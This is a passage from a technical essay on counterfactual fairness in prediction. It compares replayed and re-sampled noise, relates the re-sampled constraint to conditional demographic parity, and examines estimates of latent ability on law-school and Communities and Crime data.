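The moral reason has a weakness, since the re-sampled constraint still lets luck affect predictions. It requires only that the effects of luck have the same distribution in each group. For example, two students in group 0 with the same ability, but with ε = 0.5 and ε = −0.5, receive predictions of 68.75 and 61.25. A school that thought luck should not count would predict 65 for both.

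The stronger reason to re-sample is epistemic. Under replay, the verdict on the school's predictor depends on whether ε has a plus or a minus sign in group 1, and no experiment reveals the sign. An auditor who finds a violation is therefore relying partly on their own assumption. The re-sampled verdict depends on distributions that an auditor can estimate, provided V is available. Park and colleagues report a broader version of this argument by the statistician Philip Dawid, who held that there is no point in developing a theory of counterfactual claims about what caused an outcome, because data cannot corroborate them. They concede that nobody can validate counterfactuals without assumptions, but deny that this justifies giving up on formalising them. Even if they are right, Dawid's premise matters here, because a testable verdict is more important for a fairness requirement that someone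 must enforce than for a theory of counterfactual thought.

The choice also depends on how different the imagined world is. Park and colleagues suggest that worlds which differ only locally, or over a short time, should share more than worlds that are far apart. If S is a student's sex since birth, changing it alters 15 years of history before any homework begins, so it is hard to say what "the same distracting evening" would be in that world. If S is the name a teacher sees on a finished essay, the evening is over before S takes effect, and its consequences are already in the essay. Re-sampling therefore suits S much better when it is the student's sex since birth than when it is the name on the essay.

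### The case for replay

A student who complains of discrimination wants to know whether their own prediction would have been different. Kusner and colleagues connect their definition to the idea that the protected attribute should not be a cause of the prediction in any individual instance. Re-sampling cannot show whether a particular student's prediction would have been different, because it gives the same result for every student with the same V. In the minus model, the student with ε = 0.5 loses 7.5 points by being in group 1 instead of group 0, yet the school can truthfully reply that its predictor satisfies the re-sampled constraint. The distinction may also matter in law, since De Lara states that French law recognises algorithmic fairness only at the individual level.

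Replay uses information that re-sampling discards. Once the analyst knows V, the features often reveal ε. In the school example, a score of 75 in group 0 can only mean ε = 0.5. From this the school knows that the student ranked above three quarters of group 0, but only the plus sign in the model implies that the student would have kept this rank in group 1. Re-sampling therefore discards a fact about the student's rank in group 0 and an assumption about their rank in group 1, which makes replacing the recovered ε with a random value less odd than it may seem.

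The most persuasive argument for replay is that ε may contain more than luck. It is whatever determines the features apart from V and S, so it includes every cause the analyst did not think of or could not recover. Generali Lince and colleagues themselves give stress handling as an example of the randomness that separates two students with equal ability, but how someone handles stress is surely closer to a trait than to a chance event like having a noisy neighbour. If teachers or examinations treat stress handling differently depending on gender, re-sampling can average away exactly the kind of unfairness a student would want to challenge.

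The replay constraint addresses a better question than the re-sampled constraint, but one that is harder to answer. On balance, re-sampling is the safer default for a rule that an auditor must enforce, as long as nobody describes a pass as proof that no individual would have been treated differently. Replay is worth imposing when the analyst has a specific reason to believe in a coupling, but the analyst should still state that coupling as an assumption.

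### The same dispute in mediation analysis

Researchers who study how treatments work have faced a very similar choice. A treatment A may affect an outcome partly by changing an intermediate variable M, called a mediator. Let M(a) be the value a person's mediator would take under treatment a. The natural indirect effect is the effect on the outcome of changing a person's mediator from M(0) to M(1) while holding the treatment at 1. Like replay, it requires facts about the same person in two worlds.

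The alternative replaces each person's own M(a) with a random draw G(a) from the distribution of M(a) among people with the same observed covariates. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) explains that these randomised effects are attractive because researchers can identify them from data in a causal model where they cannot identify the natural ones. One drawback is that the randomised direct and indirect effects add up to a quantity that involves intervening on the mediator as well as the treatment, rather than to the ordinary average effect of the treatment.

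Miles (2022) raises a more serious objection in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*. A measure of an indirect effect should be zero whenever no individual has such an effect, a condition Miles calls the sharp null criterion. The randomised effects do not meet this criterion without stronger assumptions.

For example, the treatment might change the mediator from 0 to 1 in half the population, where the outcome is always 0. In the other half, the mediator is always 0 and the outcome equals the mediator. The treatment then changes nobody's outcome through the mediator, since each person lacks one of the two links. But G(1) equals 1 with probability 1/2 for everybody, including people in the second half, whose outcomes respond to it. The average outcome is therefore 1/4 under G(1) and 0 under G(0), so the randomised indirect effect is 1/4. This effect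 would be zero if the analyst knew which half each person belongs to and drew from that half. Similarly, *Non-agency interventions* concludes that the effect in its own example would be zero only if the analyst observed the hidden variable and conditioned on it.

The parallel with mediation analysis supports a warning about re-sampling, but the errors differ. In mediation analysis, a fresh draw can produce an effect that no individual has. Re-sampling in the fairness problem cannot do this when V is correct, because it compares the total effect of S. If changing S leaves every person's prediction the same, then at each V the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, and the constraint holds. Re-sampling can only miss an effect, as in the minus model, where the constraint holds even though individual predictions change. A violation of the re-sampled constraint is therefore good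 evidence that S changes somebody's prediction, but the constraint can hold whether or not S does so.

### A test for assigning causes to V or ε

How much the choice of rule matters depends on which unobserved causes the analyst puts in V and which in ε. If V is empty, the re-sampled constraint only compares whole groups. If V contains every unobserved cause, nothing remains to re-sample, and the re-sampled constraint is the same as the replayed one. Each cause moved from ε to V makes the re-sampled constraint stricter. In the outspokenness example, once V includes outspokenness, the school must compare outspoken boys with outspoken girls. Their predictions at ε = 0.5 are 68.75 and 61.25, which clearly violates the constraint.

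This requires a way to learn how outspoken each student is. If the school observes outspokenness directly, for example in a setting where teachers' reactions play no part, it can check how outspokenness relates to scores in each group. If the school must infer it from the scores, the function ψ that recovers V contains the same untestable assumption about the sign, because a score of 57.5 in group 1 means V = −0.5 in the plus model and V = 0.5 in the minus model.

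With that limit in mind, an analyst can sort the causes of the features by asking three questions about each one.

1. **Does S influence it?** If so, it belongs in neither V nor ε, because the model assumes that both are free of S's influence. It is part of how S affects the features.
2. **Would it come out the same if the same person went through the process again with the same S?** If so, it belongs in V. If it would probably come out differently, it is a candidate for ε.
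3. **Could it help people in one group and harm them in the other?** If so, it should go into V even if it would not recur, because re-sampling can hide the reversal.

The second question arises because re-sampling gives the student a new ε even when S stays the same, and allows a different result. So ε should contain only things that could have gone differently for the same student in the same group. Ability clearly belongs in V. Stress handling does too if S does not influence it, although Generali Lince and colleagues include it in the noise. A single distracting evening belongs in ε, but a neighbour who is noisy all year is harder to place. If S is race, and segregation affects where families live, the neighbour is a consequence of S and belongs in neither V nor ε.

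When S is a narrow event, such as a teacher seeing a name, the analyst should restart the process just before that event. The finished essay, including any effects of the noisy evening, then stays the same and belongs in V. Only chance influences on the marking, such as the teacher's mood, would change. A researcher can test the effect of S by sending out copies of one essay under two names, whereas no such experiment was possible for lifelong sex.

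Some causes will belong in V by this test even though the analyst cannot recover them. They stay in ε in practice, and the analyst should list them by name, because for these traits the re-sampled constraint may hide opposite effects on different people.

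## What the re-sampled constraint amounts to

The re-sampled constraint is equivalent to conditional demographic parity, so an analyst can check it by comparing groups of real people. The equivalence also helps settle an older dispute over whether counterfactual fairness is just demographic parity stated in causal language.

### The equivalence and its proof

Suppose V = ψ(X, S) for a known function ψ. Proposition 1 of Generali Lince and colleagues then states that f satisfies the re-sampled constraint exactly when, for all groups s and s′ and every value v,

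P(f(X, S) ≤ t | V = v, S = s) = P(f(X, S) ≤ t | V = v, S = s′) for every t.

The re-sampled constraint amounts to conditional demographic parity. Let μ(v, s) be the distribution of predictions among people in group s with V = v. The proof has five steps.

1. Take a person in group s with features x and compute v = ψ(x, s). This step needs V to be recoverable, since abduction would otherwise return several possible values.
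2. Set S to s′ and draw new noise ε′ from its distribution given V = v. The person's re-sampled prediction is f(φ(v, s′, ε′), s′).
3. Compare this with the people who really are in group s′ and have V = v. Their noise has the same distribution as ε′, because ε is independent of S given V. The re-sampled prediction therefore has distribution μ(v, s′).
4. The same argument with s′ = s gives μ(v, s). For this person, then, the constraint requires μ(v, s) = μ(v, s′). Conditional parity guarantees that equality for everyone, which proves one direction.
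5. Now suppose the constraint holds for everyone. As x ranges over the features found in group s, ψ(x, s) ranges over the values of V found there, so the equality holds at all of them, apart from a set with probability zero in group s. Because V is independent of S, such a set has probability zero in every other group too.

Strictly, the proof covers almost every v. If μ(v, s) changes continuously with v, the result extends to every value V can take.

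The last step needs only that every group has members at almost every value of V, so that there is always someone to compare. This is weaker than full independence, which matters more for the link with ordinary demographic parity.

In the paper's main text, the action step draws new features directly from people in group s′ with V = v, which makes step 3 true by definition. The noise assumption is what makes that draw a counterfactual. Suppose students in group 1 happen to live nearer a motorway, for reasons unrelated to V and not caused by S, and the traffic disturbs their homework. Features drawn from group 1 would then reflect the effect of the traffic, and conditional parity would correct for that effect even though S did not cause it.

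### When V is uncertain

Often the features give only a posterior distribution over V, not its exact value. The re-sampled prediction in group s′ then follows a mixture distribution, because the analyst draws V from the person's posterior and then draws a prediction from μ(V, s′). The constraint requires this mixture to be the same for every s′.

For a single person, this is weaker than equality at each v. Suppose the school now has two levels of ability, V = 1 and V = 0, each making up half of both groups, and its predictions are spread evenly over these ranges:

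| | V = 1 | V = 0 | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 65 to 72.5 | 57.5 to 65 | 57.5 to 72.5 |
| Group 1 | 57.5 to 65 | 65 to 72.5 | 57.5 to 72.5 |

Able students average 68.75 in group 0 and 61.25 in group 1. But if the two levels are equally likely given the evidence about a student, that student's mixture is uniform from 57.5 to 72.5 in either group, so the constraint holds for them.

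The constraint applies to everybody, however, and some students' features reveal more. A student in group 0 with a prediction of 71 must have V = 1, and for that student the constraint fails. A short calculation shows that this always happens when the posterior is correct and draws on all the information the predictor uses. Fix a threshold t and let

D(v) = P(f(X, S) ≤ t | V = v, S = 0) − P(f(X, S) ≤ t | V = v, S = 1).

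The constraint requires D(V) to average zero over every person's posterior. In particular, it must average zero over the people in group s whose predictions are at most t, since x and s determine who they are. Hence

E[D(V) · P(f(X, S) ≤ t | V, S = s)] = 0 for s = 0 and for s = 1.

Because V is independent of S, both averages are taken over the same distribution of V. Subtracting one from the other gives E[D(V)²] = 0, so D(V) is zero with probability one. The mixtures are therefore equal for everyone only if conditional parity holds, and Proposition 1 does not require V to be recoverable.

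*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) avoids mixtures by defining counterfactual fairness at each value of the latent variable. The calculation shows that the two formulations agree under re-sampling if the posteriors are correct.

They differ when the school infers V from poorer records than the predictor uses. If the school looks only at attendance, and attendance is unrelated to V, every posterior is fifty-fifty and the predictor in the table passes. Approximate compliance also guarantees less than it seems to. If each person's two mixtures differ by at most δ at every threshold, the same calculation shows only that E[D(V)²] is at most 2δ, so with δ = 0.01 the typical gap at a given V could be as large as 0.14.

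Uncertainty about V restricts the predictor much less under re-sampling than under replay. When X is V + ε in group 0 and V − ε in group 1, with V and ε independent and standard normal, replay rules out every predictor that varies with the score. Re-sampling allows f = X, because at each v the scores in both groups are normal with mean v and variance 1.

### Conditional and marginal parity

Conditional parity implies ordinary (marginal) demographic parity. The distribution of predictions in group s is an average of the distributions μ(v, s), weighted by how common each v is in that group. Conditional parity makes μ(v, s) the same across groups for each v, and because V and S are independent, the weights are the same too.

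In the Berkeley admissions data, department cannot serve as V because it was not independent of sex. Near-parity within departments therefore did not produce parity overall.

The converse fails. In the table of predictions, both groups have the same overall distribution, but able students lose 7.5 points on average by being in group 1, and the others gain as much. A school could build this predictor by accident if it matched students by their rank within each group and teachers rewarded ability in group 0 but penalised it in group 1. The matching would then pair able students in one group with less able students in the other. Generali Lince and colleagues use such a reversal in their synthetic experiment. A milder difference also breaks conditional parity, such as when scores follow ability closely in group 0 but are mostly luck in group 1.

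For a predictor computed from X and S, the replayed-noise constraint implies the re-sampled one, which implies marginal parity, but neither converse holds.

### Is counterfactual fairness "basically" demographic parity?

Kusner and colleagues discussed the connection in an appendix to their original paper. They show in Lemma 2 that a predictor satisfies demographic parity if it uses background variables that are computable from X and S and independent of S, and if any observed features it also uses are independent of S given those variables.

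They add that parity does not follow if the background variables remain uncertain. This is true for a predictor that averages over their possible values. Let V and ε be independent standard normal variables, with X = V in group 0 and X = V + ε in group 1. The average of V given the features is X in group 0 and X/2 in group 1. These predictions have standard deviations of 1 and about 0.71, so parity fails. Predicting with a random draw from the posterior of V would satisfy parity, because the draws across each group have the same distribution as V.

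A stronger claim came from Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*. They argue for an implication in each direction.

The proof that counterfactual fairness implies parity works by averaging the fairness condition over everyone in a group. The posteriors for the latent variables average out to the distribution of those variables in the group, which is the same in every group if the variables are independent of S. The predictions then have the same distribution in every group too. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for the Berkeley example without confounding. It concludes that, within that model, a valid statistical test of parity is also a valid test of counterfactual fairness, because a predictor that violates parity must also violate counterfactual fairness.

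For the other direction, Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies parity and define the latent variable to be its prediction, which is independent of S. They argue that a new predictor that returns this variable does not change with S and is therefore counterfactually fair.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, argues that neither counterfactual fairness nor demographic parity implies the other in general. Silva accepts that fairness implies parity in the simplest model, where S affects the features, nothing confounds that effect, and the predictor uses only the features' error terms. In other models, a predictor can be counterfactually fair without satisfying parity. For example, a predictor that uses the mother's race can be counterfactually fair with respect to the child's race and still give different predictions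 on average to children of different races. The disagreement is about scope, since fairness does imply parity in the model of V, S and ε.

Silva's objection to the other direction is more fundamental. Calling a prediction a latent variable does not stop S from influencing it. In the school example, the latent variable in Rosenblatt and Witter's construction would be 65 + 7.5z, even though S changes this prediction in the minus model.

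The counterexample uses two normally distributed potential scores for each person, X₀ in group 0 and X₁ in group 1, with correlation ρ. The predictor standardises the observed score within the person's own group:

f(X, S) = (X − μ_S)/σ_S,

where μ_S and σ_S are the group's mean and standard deviation. Its predictions are standard normal in both groups, so parity holds. Consider somebody in group 0 who scored one standard deviation above average, and whose prediction is therefore 1. In group 1 their prediction would be normal with mean ρ and variance 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.5, it would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.87. Replay is satisfied only if ρ = 1, and no experiment can reveal ρ.

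Silva also explains why the equivalence can look true. If X = S + ε, and each person keeps the same ε in both groups, a linear predictor that satisfies parity must be a function of X − S, which equals ε, so it is counterfactually fair. But this argument relies on the equation X = S + ε, which already determines what each person's score would be in the other group. Even with that equation, parity guarantees counterfactual fairness only for a restricted class of predictors, since a school could rank one group in reverse and still satisfy parity.

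Rosenblatt and Witter concede much of this. They acknowledge that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the causal model is specified, and say that their result concerns an analyst who is free to choose the model. Their claim is true in that sense. For any predictor that satisfies parity, the analyst can treat the prediction as an exogenous variable and generate the features from their distribution given the prediction and the group. This model fits the observed data perfectly, and the predictor is fair in it even under replay. For the predictor in the table, however, the model would make a less able girl the counterpart of an able boy. The analyst's freedom to choose such a model is a reason to demand evidence for the model, and does not support the predictor.

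Rosenblatt and Witter also used law school data to test one of Kusner and colleagues' methods, which predicts grades from what is left of each test score after subtracting the part explained by race and sex. If the causal model were right, these residuals would be independent of race and sex, and the predictions would satisfy parity. But a test for differences in the rank of predictions across four groups defined by race and sex gave a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. Rosenblatt and Witter present the method as nominally fair but in violation of parity. Silva replies that such a result is meaningless if the causal model is misspecified. But the result is useful evidence that the model is misspecified, and Kusner and colleagues had noted that parity makes their assumptions falsifiable.

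A simple method that maps each person's rank within their group to the same rank in the whole population passed the test, with a p-value of 0.998. It was also more accurate than the method based on latent knowledge (root mean squared error of 0.921 against 0.936). But the simple method enforces only marginal parity, so this comparison does not show that it is a better way to achieve counterfactual fairness.

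Generali Lince and colleagues describe their result as compatible with Silva's, but the two give different reasons why marginal parity is not enough. Silva's reason is that the correlation ρ between a person's scores in two worlds is unknown. Re-sampling ignores this correlation, so when V is the same for everyone, the standardised predictor satisfies the re-sampled constraint for any ρ. Under re-sampling, marginal parity is not enough only because it does not compare people with the same V.

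| Claim, for predictors computed from X and S | Replay | Re-sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness implies marginal parity | True | True |
| Marginal parity implies fairness | False, even if V is the same for everyone | True if V is the same for everyone; false in general |
| Conditional parity implies fairness | False, as in the minus model | True, by Proposition 1 |
| Every predictor with marginal parity is fair in some causal model that fits the data | True, but that model may be wrong | True, with the same caveat |

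"Basically demographic parity" is thus a fair description of the re-sampled constraint when V is empty. Any difference from parity comes from what the analyst puts in V.

### The constraint within causal fairness analysis

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, offer a way to place these constraints on one scale. They write the effect of S within any set of people as an average of individual effects. Let u stand for one setting of all the exogenous variables, here V and ε, and let E be the information that picks out the set. Applied to a prediction threshold t, their formula reads

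P(f_s′ ≤ t | E) − P(f_s ≤ t | E) = Σᵤ [1(f_s′(u) ≤ t) − 1(f_s(u) ≤ t)] P(u | E),

where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Setting this difference to zero gives marginal parity if E contains no information, the re-sampled constraint if E is V = v, and replay if E specifies u completely. The formula also shows why the minus model goes undetected. At t = 65, when S changes from 0 to 1, the bracket equals 1 for every student with positive ε and −1 for every student with negative ε, so its average over ε is zero.

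Conditioning on more specific information can reveal effects that cancel out in the population. In a hiring example from Plečko and Bareinboim, the direct effect of sex averages zero over all applicants, but among younger applicants women are 20 percentage points less likely than men to be hired, and among older applicants the difference reverses. Conditioning on V can similarly reveal effects that vary with ability.

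Generali Lince and colleagues fit their model into this framework by treating V as "business-necessary". The term comes from the American law of disparate impact, which may permit the use of a variable correlated with a protected attribute if it is relevant to the business. *Mind the Gap* (2024) refines the idea by classifying each causal pathway as discriminatory, weakly necessary or strongly necessary, and keeps some limits on the weakly necessary ones. "Business-necessary" is an odd label for V, because business necessity excuses a disparity and V causes none, being independent of S. "Admissible" is a better word, since the only assumption behind the constraint is that predictions may depend on V.

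Once V is fixed, the constraint rules out only the total unfair influence of S. Their further claim that it rules out any unfair direct or indirect influence is too strong, because the two can cancel. Suppose students in group 0 keep their scores but the school applies its fair formula for group 1, 65 + 1.5(score − 60). Their average prediction rises from 65 to 80, a direct effect of 15 points. If their scores then change to what they would have been in group 1, the average falls back to 65, an indirect effect of −15 points.

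This also matters legally, because Plečko and Bareinboim associate the doctrine of disparate treatment with the direct effect. Their structural test for direct discrimination is whether the decision takes S as an input, and the school's fair predictor does.

Silva disagrees with Plečko and Bareinboim about a case with the same arithmetic. Let an employee's performance be X = −S + U₁ and their salary Y = S + X + U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are independent of S and of each other. Group 0 performs better by one unit and group 1 gets one extra unit of pay, so the two effects cancel and Y = U₁ + U₂. By Silva's account, Plečko and Bareinboim object that this salary would count as counterfactually fair even though it plainly depends on sex and fails to reward the better performers. Silva answers that the definition is meant for designing predictors, and that an analyst who regards the difference in performance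 as legitimate should allow the path from S to X.

Silva's answer is sound, but it leaves the decision to the analyst. If biased marking lowered the scores in group 1, the school's 15 points correct for that. If the scores measure what students have learned, and the school considers that a legitimate basis for prediction, the points are a bonus for belonging to group 1.

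## Recovering the latent variable from data

Conditional parity compares people with the same V, but V is unobserved. Generali Lince and colleagues leave estimating ψ, the function that recovers V, to existing methods. These methods differ mainly in how much of the causal model the analyst must assume.

### Three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of increasingly strong assumptions. Level 1 uses only observed features that S does not influence, so it requires a list of those features but no equations. If nothing confounds S, these features have the same distribution in every group, so a feature whose distribution differs between groups does not belong on the list. A Level 1 predictor satisfies the fairness constraint under both replay and re-sampling.

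A wrong causal graph can put the wrong features on the list. In an example from Ma, Zhang and Guo (2023), in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, race S affects education X₁, education affects salary Y, and salary affects the car a person buys, X₂:

X₁ = S + U + ε₁,  Y = X₁ + ε₂,  X₂ = Y + ε₃.

An analyst who reverses the last arrow will assume that the car affects salary and that race does not affect the car. But changing S from 0 to 1 changes the car variable, X₂, by 1. The analyst could detect the mistake from the data here, because the average of X₂ also differs by 1 between the groups. Ma and colleagues then propose a method that needs no causal graph, but it still assumes that the causes of Y predict it equally well in every group. They accept that counterfactual fairness is impossible in principle without any causal model.

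Level 2 assumes that latent variables cause the features with some noise, as V does in X = φ(V, S, ε). The analyst specifies a distribution for each feature given V and S, then uses these distributions to calculate a posterior for each person's V. The data can contradict some of the model's implications, such as that features are independent among people with the same V and S. Level 2 suits re-sampling because these distributions do not determine how a person's own ε would affect their features in the other group.

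Level 3 models each feature as a function of its observed causes plus an error, and uses the residuals as inputs to the predictor. A residual contains everything about the person that the observed causes do not explain, so it combines V and ε, which makes Level 3 suitable for replay.

If the errors are independent of S, the residuals must have the same distribution in every group. In the school example they differ, because subtracting the group averages leaves 10ε in group 0 and 5ε in group 1, so any residual above 5 belongs to group 0. Dividing by each group's spread makes the distributions match, but the sign of ε in group 1 remains an assumption.

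### The law-school model

Kusner and colleagues tried Levels 2 and 3 on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. It records each student's race, sex, earlier grade-point average (GPA), entrance exam score (LSAT) and first-year average grade (FYA). A school would like to predict FYA. They could not use Level 1, because they believed that race and sex affect all three scores.

Their Level 2 model has one latent variable, the student's "knowledge", which plays the role of V. Let S stand for race and sex together, and let N(m, σ²) be a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ². The model is

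V ~ N(0, 1)
GPA ~ N(b₁ + λ₁V + w₁S, σ²)
LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b₂ + λ₂V + w₂S))
FYA ~ N(λ₃V + w₃S, 1).

The posterior distribution of V has no simple formula here, so they used the statistical program Stan to sample from it. Stan's sampler moves among possible values of V and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Their general algorithm copies each training record once for every sampled value, attaches that value, and fits the predictor to the enlarged dataset. For Level 3 they regressed GPA and LSAT separately on race and sex, then predicted FYA from the two residuals. Tests on the fifth of the students held out from fitting gave these root mean squared errors in 2017:

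| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add (Level 3) | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair K (Level 2, latent-only) | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

Fair Add's squared error is about 0.08 higher than the full regression's, and Fair K's is about 0.10 higher. This ordering makes sense because Fair Add's two residuals keep more information than Fair K's single latent variable.

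Kusner and colleagues then assumed that the Level 2 model was true and used it to simulate students with their race or sex changed. The predictions of the two unconstrained regressions shifted with race but hardly with sex, because the model's fitted weights were similar for men and women (0.93 and 1.06 for GPA, 1.1 for both on the LSAT). Such a simulation can reveal unfairness only under the assumption that the model is true, which it cannot test.

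At least one part of the model is wrong. The model fixes the variance of FYA at 1 for students with the same V and S. If that were correct, no predictor could have a mean squared error below 1, but the full regression achieved 0.76. The model is therefore also wrong about how much a first-year grade reveals about V.

Later researchers have kept returning to these data. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024), for example, compares a predictor that satisfies the original kind of counterfactual fairness with random, full and unaware ones. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, examined the residuals more closely. In their version GPA also affects the LSAT, and a hidden common cause may make the two errors correlated. The data cannot generally reveal that correlation, so they vary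 it:

1. Fit the model with uncorrelated errors and train a predictor on its residuals.
2. Refit the model with an assumed correlation, and use it to generate counterfactual students.
3. Measure how much the predictions change, and find the worst case for correlations up to a chosen limit.

They report that even with strong confounding, the residual-based predictors stayed fairer than predictors that use all the features, with or without S.

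The harm done by correlated errors depends on which variables the regression includes. Let GPA = 2S + e₁ and LSAT = GPA + e₂, where S is a fair coin and the errors have variance 1 and correlation 0.5. An analyst who correctly believes that S affects the LSAT only through GPA might regress LSAT on GPA alone. The fitted slope is then 1.25 instead of 1, and the residual, apart from a constant, is e₂ − 0.25e₁ − 0.5S, which changes with S. Adding S to the regression removes this dependence and gives the residual e₂ − 0.5e₁. In linear models, it is therefore safer to include S in every equation, even when the causal graph has no direct arrow from S to the outcome.

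### An estimate of V is not V

Suppose ability V now varies in the school example, taking the values 1 and −1 with equal probability in both groups. Scores are 70 + 5V + 10ε in group 0 and 60 + 5V + 5ε in group 1. In group 1, a score above 60 means V = 1 and a score below 60 means V = −1. In group 0, scores from 65 to 75 are equally likely under either value of V, so the posterior mean of V is 0 for those scores.

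| Posterior mean of V | Share of group 0 | Share of group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | none |
| 1 | 25% | 50% |

Proxy leakage occurs when an estimate of V carries information about S. The posterior mean of V does this, even though V itself is independent of S. Everyone with an estimate of 0 belongs to group 0, so the school cannot compare the groups at that value. Comparing average estimates would not reveal the leakage, because the average is 0 in both groups.

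A better approach is to draw a value of V at random from each student's posterior. If the posterior is correct, the draws and the features have the same joint distribution as the true V and the features. For example, group 0 students with a draw of 1 have scores spread evenly from 65 to 85, as do those whose true V is 1. The school can therefore test conditional parity by comparing groups at each drawn value, provided the posterior uses every feature that the predictor uses. A quarter of the draws in group 0 differ from the student's true V, so a draw is not a reliable description of any one student's ability.

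In their law-school experiments, Generali Lince and colleagues use the posterior mean

E[V | GPA, LSAT, FYA, S].

This estimate is not V, and it also uses FYA, the grade that the model has to predict and that no school has when an applicant applies. Kusner and colleagues had warned that an analyst can use the outcome to learn the causal model but not to infer a new person's latent variables. The problem is worse because the base predictor of Generali Lince and colleagues takes the estimate of V as an input, and so indirectly receives information about the grade it has to predict.

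Estimating V from the same first-year grade (FYA) that is being predicted can make the prediction error misleadingly low. For example, let GPA, LSAT and FYA each equal V plus independent noise, with V and all the noise terms standard normal. The posterior mean of V is (GPA + LSAT)/3 without the grade and (GPA + LSAT + FYA)/4 with it. The best linear prediction of FYA has a mean squared error of 1.33 from the first estimate and 0.67 from the second. A forecast made without the grade could not get below 1, the variance of the grade's noise. The law-school errors in the 2026 paper that rest on the second kind of estimate therefore do not show how well a school could predict an applicant's grade. A school can use past students' grades to fit the equations, but it must then infer an applicant's V from GPA, LSAT and S alone.

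### Learning V with an autoencoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE) estimates V without hand-written equations. One neural network, the encoder, turns a person's record into a distribution over latent values, and another, the decoder, reconstructs the record from a value drawn from that distribution. Generali Lince and colleagues use a single latent number and train both networks to minimise the reconstruction error plus half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal. Their estimate of V is the mean of the encoder's distribution, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

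Nothing in this objective separates V from S. In the causal model, V and S both shape the features, but the decoder receives only the latent number. If S affects many features, the networks can reduce the reconstruction error by storing its influence in that number. If the decoder also received S, storing that influence would reduce the error less.

To reduce the leakage, they also train a "Fair VAE", which adds a penalty of ten times the maximum mean discrepancy between the two groups' estimates. The maximum mean discrepancy is a distance between distributions, and the version they use is zero only if the distributions match.

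Kusner and colleagues criticised an earlier penalty as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for counterfactual fairness. That penalty pushed people with the same features towards the same posterior in both groups, which is a mistake if S affects the features. In the school example, a score of 68 means V = 1 in group 1 but leaves V uncertain in group 0. The 2026 penalty compares whole groups, which is easier to defend because V has the same distribution in both, but the same criticism applies. The correct posterior means in the table above differ between the groups, so the penalty would push the encoder away from them. An estimate equal to V in group 0 and −V in group 1 would incur no penalty, although it matches able students with less able ones.

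Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Counterfactual Fairness through Auxiliary Variables*, also argue that inferred knowledge can remain correlated with race. They add a latent cause of S that also affects the outcome, and another latent variable to control the balance between fairness and accuracy. A predictor that uses such a cause, like one that uses a mother's race, can be counterfactually fair and still carry information about S.

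### How much harm leakage does

Generali Lince and colleagues tested two kinds of error on synthetic data, where the main feature X is V plus noise in one group and −V plus noise in the other. Their measure of unfairness is the mean squared gap, among people with the same V, between each group's prediction quantiles and the average of the groups' quantiles. It is zero under conditional parity and 0.33 for their unconstrained predictor.

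Their corrected predictor's unfairness stayed below 0.05 when independent normal noise was added to V. This is only partly reassuring. If the noise hid V completely, the correction would only equalise the groups' overall distributions, which leaves an unfairness of 0.083 on these data. The test also used the same noise for both groups, whereas the school's scores are more informative about V in group 1 than in group 0.

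Leakage from the features did much more damage. When V was replaced by (1 − λ)V + λX, unfairness rose roughly in proportion to λ before levelling off, while the prediction error fell towards zero. People with the same value of X already have nearly the same unconstrained prediction, so as the estimate approaches X, the predictions being compared differ less and there is almost nothing to correct. An unexpectedly small loss of accuracy can therefore be a sign of leakage.

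The experiments also used Communities and Crime, a dataset with more than 100 features describing US communities. The figures below are relative to the unconstrained predictor, which scores 1 on both measures.

| Method | Error, VAE | Error, Fair VAE | Unfairness, VAE | Unfairness, Fair VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional parity | 1.106 | 1.324 | 0.065 | 0.000 |
| Latent-only | 1.344 | 1.632 | 0.043 | 0.000 |
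| Marginal parity | 1.296 | 1.296 | 0.275 | 0.081 |

Each unfairness figure relies on its own estimate of V, so the measure of unfairness changes along with the predictor. For example, the marginal-parity method's unfairness falls from 0.275 to 0.081, even though its correction ignores V and its relative error stays at 1.296. For the conditional-parity method, the penalty seems to remove the remaining unfairness while making predictions considerably less accurate, but that drop may also reflect the change in measure.

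Demographic parity gives better evidence because measuring it does not involve V. The conditional-parity method's violation of demographic parity fell from 0.147 to 0.001 of the unconstrained level, so the penalty removed information about S from the predictions. That does not make the new estimate a better measure of V, and it is hard to say what the "intrinsic ability" of a community would be.

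### Is V really independent of S?

The assumption that V is independent of S cannot be tested in the law-school model. Suppose V averaged δ higher in group 1, and the weight on S in each equation were lower by λδ, where λ is that equation's weight on V. The two changes cancel, so GPA, LSAT and FYA have the same distribution as before. The data therefore fit a difference in average ability as well as they fit a direct effect of S on the scores. Assuming independence attributes the entire average gap in scores between groups to S.

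This is partly a moral decision, although calling V "intrinsic ability" makes it sound like a measurement. The decision means that no part of the average difference between the groups can justify different predictions. A school that does not want to pass on the effects of unequal schooling may have good reason to decide this. But V is then a hypothetical quantity that excludes every effect of S on a student's education, not the skill the student has on arrival.

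The independence assumption is also an empirical claim about the people in the dataset, and selection can make it false. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that models with independent noise treat S as if it had been assigned in a randomised trial. For law school, this implies that if the men who applied had been born female, they would look just like the women who applied. But some of those men might never have taken the LSAT if they had been born female, and in the 1950s many would not have gone to college.

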